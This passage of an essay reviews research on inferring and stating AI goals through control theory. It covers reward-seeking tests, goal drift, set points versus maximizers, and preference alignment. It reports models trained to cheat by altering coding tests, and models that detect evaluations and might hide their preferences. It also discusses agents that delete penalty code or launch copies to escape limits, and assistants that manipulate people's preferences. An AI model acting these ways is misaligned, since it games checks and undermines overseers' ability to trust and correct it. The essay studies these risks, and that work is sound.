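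The method also gave sensible results on models that Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had taught two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. In one of the style experiments, the average gap was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for a cheating version and 2 for the original. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted cheating more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

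This is the strongest of these tests for distinguishing goals that produce the same behaviour in training, but it can't show why the grader affects the model's behaviour. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid retraining and protect another goal, and the definition of reward-seeking covers both. A controller could also produce the gap if it perceived the likely grade and acted to keep it high. The extra training also creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. Models often failed to recall the documents during complex tasks, so the absence of a gap is weak evidence that a model isn't reward-seeking.

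### Disturbing the agent and watching it recover

An agent that holds to a goal should return to it after a disturbance, and long conversations contain many. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such drift keeps growing or levels off.

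Dongre and colleagues tested three open models, all much less capable than those of late 2026. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in a formal style, while later instructions pushed it to be more conversational or to add an anecdote. In another, models played customers with fixed goals who were shopping or booking flights. The researchers measured drift, D, as the difference between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

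Drift levelled off in both tasks. Reminding the simulated customers of their goals at the fourth and seventh turns reduced average drift by 6 to 12 per cent, and another model's ratings of how well they kept to their goals rose by 16 to 27 per cent. To explain this, Dongre and colleagues proposed that restoring forces pull a model back towards an equilibrium. They fitted the change from one turn to the next with a straight line,

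change in D = a + bD,

which predicts no change when D is −a/b. They interpret a negative slope, b, as evidence of a restoring force. For two versions of the Llama model, the estimates were:

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Equilibrium drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

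A negative slope doesn't imply a restoring force. After someone rolls a six with a die, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one it is 2.5 higher. A line fitted to these changes has a slope of −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5, although nothing pulls the die back. The fitted line also implies that

next deviation from equilibrium = (1 + b) × present deviation.

At a slope of −1, the drift at the next turn doesn't depend on the drift at the present one. The larger model's slopes are so close to −1 that its drift could be random variation around an average. At −2.44, each deviation would lead to a bigger one in the opposite direction, so the smaller model's equilibrium with reminders would be unstable. The estimates are probably very rough because the conversations were so short. The larger model's equilibrium rose slightly with reminders, although Dongre and colleagues describe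 the shift as consistently downward.

Even a clear return to equilibrium wouldn't show that the model has a reference, so "settling point" is the safer description. A record of drift, like a record of body weight, is consistent with either a set point or a settling point. The drift might level off because the original instructions stay in the conversation and keep influencing each reply, without the model comparing anything with a target. The model has no access to GPT-4.1's probabilities, so it can't be controlling this measure of drift, though it might be controlling something related, such as the number of bullet points. The reminders aren't evidence of control by the model either, since they came from outside at fixed turns, whether or not the model had drifted.

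The test for the controlled variable could take this further, because the experimenter introduces a known disturbance and looks for the action that opposes it. None of these studies carries out the full test on an AI agent, and there may be no published example. Software agents would be convenient to test, since an experimenter can control everything they sense. Suppose a coding agent keeps a program's tests passing. The experimenter could break a feature that the tests don't cover, in a file that the agent reads. An agent that controls the test results would leave the fault alone, while one that controls whether the program works would repair it. The experimenter could then hide the file and check that the repairs stop.

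Most work in 2026 that applies control theory to AI agents aims to design them or keep them stable, rather than to infer their goals. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study agents that can adjust their own settings, switch strategies or revise their objectives while running, and derive conditions for stability. Their equations include the goal as a variable, but they don't try to infer it from behaviour. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, describes a program that learns which instructions, examples and checks to give a language model whose weights stay fixed. The program adjusts these to get better results, so in a feedback loop they are the controller's output rather than the controlled variable named in the title.

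### Prompts, mixed goals and suspicion

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from its prompt, so a test reveals the goal it has under that prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of tasks. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. The useless key in the grid also shows that what a model learned in training can compete with the goal in its prompt.

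An agent with several goals can look as if it has none. In one experiment by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The odds overwhelmingly favoured "device" until they allowed the agent to change its goal, and then overwhelmingly favoured "agent". They made each change improbable because the agent explanation could fit any path if changes were unlimited. Højmark and colleagues have a related problem, since their method compares only the parties they thought to include, and a model might give more weight to something else, such as its developer's published rules.

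Models that suspect a test are harder to test. When researchers stated the preferences of users and graders in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward this. Siding with the users would have counted as evidence against reward-seeking, but the model's reasoning showed that it was seeking reward. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often detect when they are being evaluated. Training a belief into the model avoids putting an obvious clue in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will always work, because a more capable model might notice the implanted belief and hide its preferences.

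## Stating a goal as a set point or as a quantity to maximize

An experimenter tests an agent to infer its goal, whereas someone who builds an agent knows what they want and has to write it down. They can state the goal as a set point, such as "keep the room at 20 degrees", or as a quantity to maximize, such as "get as much warmth as possible for the money". Some AI safety researchers argue that a powerful AI would be less dangerous if its goals were set points.

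### Writing a set point as a reward

A designer can turn any set point into a reward by reversing the sign of the squared error:

−(p − r)².

A designer can also use a set point to make an agent maximize. A heating system with a reference of 1,000 degrees will run its boiler flat out, because it never gets near the target. Multiplying out the reward gives

−r² + 2rp − p².

The −r² term is constant. With r at 1,000 and the room at 35 degrees, 2rp is 70,000 and p² is only 1,225, so the reward rises almost linearly with the temperature.

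*The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of essays, treats feedback loops as the basis of psychology and proposes them as a safe design for AI. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that it matters whether the agent can reach the best value of a variable, not whether the designer asks it to maximize or minimize that variable. He contrasts stocking a warehouse, where too much is as bad as too little, with making a billion dollars, which takes planning and creative strategy.

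### Targets, trade-offs and mistakes

With a reference temperature of 20 degrees, warming a 15-degree room by one degree raises the reward by 9. Warming a 19-degree room by one degree raises it by 1, and warming a 20-degree room by one degree lowers it by 1. An agent that maximizes warmth gains the same from every degree, so it always has a reason to add another. If fuel has a price, the agent will stop when the next degree isn't worth the cost, but the designer may not know in advance at what temperature that will happen.

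Set points alone don't determine how to trade one goal off against another. Suppose a living room and a bedroom are each 4 degrees below their set points, and the boiler can supply only 6 degrees of warming between them. Minimizing the sum of the squared errors gives each room 3 degrees. If the living room's squared error counts double, the living room gets about 3.3 degrees and the bedroom 2.7. The designer has to supply these weights, which set the rate of exchange between the goals, as weights in a utility function do. Squaring the errors also keeps the agent from neglecting one room altogether. A utility function in which each extra degree is worth less than the last would share out the heat too, but an agent that maximized total warmth, with a degree in the living room worth slightly more, would put all 6 degrees there and leave the bedroom cold.

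Small mistakes have similar effects whether the goal is a set point or a quantity to maximize. If the designer of a controller sets the reference at 22 degrees instead of 20, an error of 10 per cent, the room will be at 22. An agent that maximizes p − o²/30, where p is the room's temperature and o is the heat it supplies, will supply 15 degrees of heat to a room that would otherwise be at 5, bringing it to 20. If the designer makes the penalty on heat 10 per cent too low, the room reaches 21.7. The forms differ more when the designer forgets something. Without any penalty on heat, the maximizer heats the room as far as the boiler allows, while the controller still stops at 20, though it will burn any amount of fuel to get there.

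Either kind of agent can go wrong if it can alter its own sensor. An agent whose goal is a reading of 20 could hold a candle to the thermometer, and one that maximizes the reading could use a blowtorch, but both would leave the room cold. The designer can try to prevent this by defining the goal by the room's actual temperature, T, and having the agent maximize the expected value of −(T − 20)². The agent then treats the thermometer as evidence about T and has no reason to use the candle, because it knows the room will stay cold. This solution works for both kinds of goal, but the agent needs a model of how its sensor works. A simple controller has no such model, so a false reading of 20 fully meets its goal. The colour-inverting lens redirected the robot that shot at blue for the same reason.

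### Whether bounded goals are mild

The standard example of a dangerous maximizer is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and uses up everything else to make them. Supporters of bounded goals would have it make exactly 100. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent with a set point stops acting once the error is zero.
2. An agent that has stopped acting does little further damage.
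3. So agents with set points are mild.

They add that living things already work this way. An animal needs certain amounts of food, warmth and company, and both too much and too little food harm it. They also expect an agent with bounded goals to resist shutdown less than a maximizer would, because it has less to lose.

An agent that reaches its set point may still have to keep acting. In cold weather, a thermostat has to keep the heating on to hold a room at 20 degrees, and even an integrating controller with zero error has to keep offsetting the heat loss. An agent can stop only if the result lasts without further action. This is more likely with paperclips than with room temperature, since a finished paperclip usually stays finished.

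An agent that reasons about probabilities may never be certain that it has finished. Suppose the reward is −(n − 100)², where n is the number of paperclips, and the agent has counted 100 but there is a 1 per cent chance that its count is off by one. The expected loss is 0.01. A recount that cuts the chance of a mistake to 1 in 10,000 gains the agent 0.0099, and another that cuts it to 1 in a million gains 0.000099. If each recount reduces the reward by 0.001, the agent will recount once and stop. If recounting doesn't reduce the reward, the agent will never have a reason to stop. It might also build a fortress around the paperclips in case somebody takes one.

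Supporters reply that whoever ordered the paperclips probably wants to take them away, so the goal shouldn't require the number to stay at 100 forever. They would also give the agent many goals, each with diminishing returns, so that it would leave a wall half-built to attend to something more pressing. They would apply diminishing returns to safety checks too, since an agent might otherwise use all its resources to confirm that it had done no harm. This design is sensible, but the agent stops because of its competing goals rather than the target of 100.

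An AI made lazy by a penalty on effort could get around the penalty by deleting the part of its code that makes it lazy, or by launching a copy without that part. Byrnes compares this to a person taking Adderall. Either step takes little work and brings the AI slightly closer to its goal. Supporters of the penalty answer that copying also takes effort and that an agent should be responsible for whatever its copies do. Their answer works if the goal counts the effort and side effects of everything the agent sets in motion, but not if it counts only the agent's own effort, since the copy's work would then go unpenalized.

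The second step of the argument ignores what an agent may do to keep the error at zero. Byrnes imagines Joe, a startup founder with two young children. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder the children in exactly ten years. Joe's goal of having two living children is bounded, and his error is zero today because both are alive. He still spends the next ten years acquiring money, befriending the police chief and staying alive. He also avoids LSD and Buddhist enlightenment in case they make him less driven. A thermostat in Joe's position would do nothing until the error appeared. It is mild because it can't foresee a disturbance, and an agent that can foresee one won't be mild just because it has the same kind of goal.

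A set point removes one motive for extreme behaviour, the desire for ever more of something. The agent still has motives to make certain of the result and to protect it, and these get stronger as it gets better at planning. Byrnes also doubts that bounded goals would become universal, because many people want AIs that can earn a billion dollars and will try to build them.

### Set points in a prompt

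A designer can give a language model a set point just by describing it. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposed tests in which AI agents must keep several needs within bounds and share resources. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reduced such tasks to a few numbers and gave them to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Newer models had long overtaken both by late 2026.

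In the simplest task, each of two models had to keep one variable near a target. At each step the model chose how much to consume, which raised the variable, and then a random change moved the variable up or down. If the variable was too high, the model could only consume nothing and wait. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps and could see the full history of the current run. Both models mostly succeeded.

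They did much worse with two variables, A and B, even though the two were independent and had the same target of 100. These are some of the steps from one of GPT-4o mini's runs:

| Step | Amounts consumed (A, B) | A minus target | B minus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 12 | 0, 5 | +3 | +33 |
| 35 | 0, 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0, 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

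The model kept A close to its target throughout but pushed B further and further from its own. In another run, it kept both variables close to their targets for about 40 steps, but then B began to climb and finished 227 above its target.

A third task had no target. The model divided up to 10 units a step between two goods with diminishing returns, so it should have split the units fairly evenly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did this at first, but from step 11 it gave all 10 units to one good and ended with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other. A hint in the prompt that balance was necessary improved performance but didn't eliminate the problem. In a fourth task, which involved harvesting a resource that regrows, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little.

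Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway maximizers. Their explanations include that training taught the models to maximize by default and that the models imitate their own earlier actions. Imitation seems to fit the run in the table better. The amounts of B went 20, 25, 30, 35 and eventually 310, 315, 320, 325, which looks more like continuing a number sequence than trying to get more of B. The models didn't need the history to do the task, so repeating the runs without it would be a good test of this explanation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out the failures by reading the logs and don't report overall failure rates, so it isn't clear how common runaways were.

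The results show that stating a goal as a set point doesn't turn an agent into a feedback controller. The prompt gave the target and the model had access to the error, but nothing guaranteed that a larger error would lead to a correction.

### Human values as predictions

If an AI is to serve people, its designer also has to decide how to state what people want. Behaviour alone can't settle this, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. One proposal, debated among AI safety researchers, is to look for values in the brain's control loops. It treats the brain as a hierarchy of feedback loops that act to minimize the error in predicting their own inputs. A small error produces a signal that feels good, and a large error produces one that feels bad. Some of the predictions hardly ever change, and these serve as goals.

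The idea comes from active inference, which explains arm movement in the same way. In Filan's podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea. If they aren't, they can remove the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup. The theory's boldest claim is that the same equations describe both. Kulveit thinks the claim that the brain predicts its sensory input is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but says that the extension to action is disputed.

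On its own, such a brain would only try to make its surroundings predictable, so the theory includes "fixed priors", predictions that experience can't change. If body temperature drops, for example, the brain can't learn to expect a colder body, so it has to act. Learned predictions can then help fulfil the fixed ones. Someone who has learned that they wear a sweater in cold weather predicts that they will have one on, so they pick it up on the way out. Kulveit thinks "prior" is an unfortunate name for these fixed predictions. "Set point" would be clearer, and the person who made the proposal about values eventually accepted that term too.

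That concession weakens the proposal. A prediction that experience can't change is just a reference signal, so the theory reduces to the claim that people act to bring the world closer to certain fixed states. As with the reward −(p − r)², all the information about what someone values is in the list of set points, which the theory doesn't supply. Critics also point out that people like some surprises and dislike some routines. Designers often reward learning agents for seeking unpredictable situations, because this helps the agents learn, and evolution may have done something similar. The proposal's author suggested that a higher loop might have a set point for surprise and cause restlessness when there was too little. A critic replied that this loop would have to overpower all the others, which would be acting to avoid surprise.

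The evidence for the proposal is also weaker than it looks, because any competent agent tends to behave predictably once it has learned its environment. Someone who eats the same few meals every week may like those meals rather than familiarity. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives prediction error a different role. He studies how people choose new goals, with expected prediction error as an example of a higher-order objective that depends on the agent itself instead of an outside task. Prediction error could help people choose goals in this way without making up all their values.

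Filan objects in the interview that wanting and predicting should respond differently to a mismatch. A person who predicts that they will see a cup shouldn't be able to satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of one. Further predictions, about the weight of the cup and the taste of the tea, would rule out the picture, but a good enough simulation would satisfy those too. This is the same problem as the candle and the thermometer, and it matters for an AI that tries to satisfy people by reducing errors in their brains, because such an AI might give them heroin.

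*Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) raises a more general objection in reply to Ratoff, who argued that human-like AIs would have goals in the form of prediction errors, so we needn't worry about an intelligent AI with arbitrary goals. The essay argues that an AI that only acts like an average human is of little use, and that the danger comes from AIs whose goals could be almost anything. Stating a goal as a prediction doesn't make it a good one, since an AI could have a fixed prediction that the world is full of paperclips.

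Byrnes objects to looking for a single theory of the brain. Nobody tries to explain the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and the kidney's filtering of blood with one principle, and Byrnes thinks the brain is similar. Feedback is important in the brain but often lacks a clear set point. The neurons that drive hunger respond to hormones from the stomach, gut and fat cells. They affect pain tolerance and body heat as well as appetite, and nothing obviously compares a measurement with a target. Not all emotions work like error signals, either. Angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, which increases their anger. People also skip a drink to avoid needing the toilet later, even though the loop for that need has no error to correct yet. Describing every pleasure as the correction of an error would imply that anyone who enjoys heroin was previously suffering from a shortage of it.

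These examples are a problem for a theory in which every emotion is the error signal of a simple loop. Particular drives, such as hunger, may still have set points. Byrnes is enthusiastic about finding out whether they do, but warns that it will be hard. Even if people who lacked iodine preferred iodized salt, they might have learned that it made them feel better, without having an inborn loop for iodine.

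### Preferences as changing states

Most developers state human goals as preferences. People, or other AI models, compare a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) explains that this method assumes a model that follows people's preferences will also follow their values, and reviews reasons to doubt it. A preference may be fleeting or rest on false information, and people who have few options may learn to want less. In two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, about half the participants made choices that don't fit standard models of rational preference. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to record why people hold their values, which would help exclude values that come from manipulation or addiction.

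Better records don't help if the AI is changing the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose a heating assistant's reward is −(p − r)², where r is now the temperature the occupant likes. If the room is at 19 degrees and the occupant likes 22, the assistant can heat the room by 3 degrees or persuade the occupant that 19 is pleasant. Both bring the error to zero, and persuasion may be easier.

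Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, deal with this by treating preferences as part of the system that the AI affects. At each step there is a state of the world, a state of the person's beliefs and a state of their preferences. All three can change depending on what the AI does and how it presents information. The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, within five constraints. In the heating example, they might look like this:

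| Constraint | What it requires | Heating example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the person's preferences | Comfort and saving don't pull against each other all winter |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves afterwards | They are glad in spring about how the winter went |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay near where they would have been otherwise | The temperature they like doesn't shift far |
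| Epistemic integrity | Factual mistakes behind preferences don't grow | They don't come to believe false claims about gas prices |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI preserves options when it is unsure what the person wants | They can still turn the dial themselves |

This combines the two ways of stating a goal, since the assistant maximizes one quantity while keeping others within limits. It also makes some weaknesses easier to see. Whether the person approves depends on their preferences at the end, which the assistant has helped to form. An occupant it has persuaded to like 19 degrees will probably be content in spring. Reflective endorsement therefore depends on the limit on the assistant's influence.

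That limit compares the person's preferences with the ones they would have had under some baseline, such as no assistant. Suppose the occupant would have liked 22 degrees every month from November to February without the assistant, but with it they like 22, 21, 20 and then 19. The gaps are 0, 1, 2 and 3 degrees, which total 6. Kanwal and Tran cap both the total and the gap at each step. The second cap, as written, limits distance from the baseline, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With caps of 6 in total and 2 in any month, the gradual shift to 19 fails, while a sudden drop to 20 in December passes.

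The choice of baseline is also a moral choice. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational AI. They concede that comparing with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because helping that person may mean changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues, whose mathematical framework they build on, tried to avoid such choices by accepting only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so an AI that applies the test might rarely help anyone.

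### Which goal an assistant should serve

The person who tends to return to 90 kilograms but wants to weigh 75 has two goals that conflict. Suppose hunger pulls their weight, W, towards 90 with a strength of 4, and their diet pulls it towards 75 with a strength of 1. The combined pull is

4(90 − W) + (75 − W) = 5(87 − W).

An observer who disturbed this person's weight would find a single controller with a gain of 5 and a reference of 87, which matches neither goal. The maximizer model also predicts a weight of 87, because −4(90 − W)² − (75 − W)² is highest there. Both models can represent the conflict and predict its result, but neither settles whether an assistant should order the salad or the chips.

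In PCT, higher loops set the references of lower ones, so the assistant could decide which goal to serve by choosing the highest loop it can find. This makes sense when the hierarchy is working normally. If someone turns up the heating to make their guests comfortable, an assistant should care more about the guests' comfort than the dial setting. But a loop's place in the hierarchy shows only which references it sets, not how much its goal matters. A person with anorexia may treat a dangerously low weight as a matter of principle, and a doctor would rightly put their hunger first, even though it is lower in the hierarchy.

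Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. They say it is unclear which of these should have authority, but they suggest revising a practical goal when it undermines the commitment it was meant to serve, as when someone works so hard to support their family that they never see them. Their requirement of inner coherence can't settle the dieter's case, because persuading the dieter to accept 90 kilograms would end the conflict just as helping them reach 75 would. They accept that once preferences can change, judging which changes are improvements requires further moral commitments. Control theory can state such commitments precisely as references and gains, and utility theory can state them as weights, but neither provides a reason to choose one commitment over another.

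An assistant could try to avoid the choice by preserving the person's ability to pursue whatever they turn out to want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure of people's power to achieve a wide variety of possible goals. They would have AI agents maximize it "softly", and cautiously suggest that this would be safer than giving the agents a utility function directly. Such an assistant wouldn't need to know whether the dieter's real goal was 75 or 90. But dieters sometimes ask for fewer options, for example by telling an assistant not to order food after ten at night. An assistant that refused in order to keep their options open would be favoring their late-night hunger over their diet.
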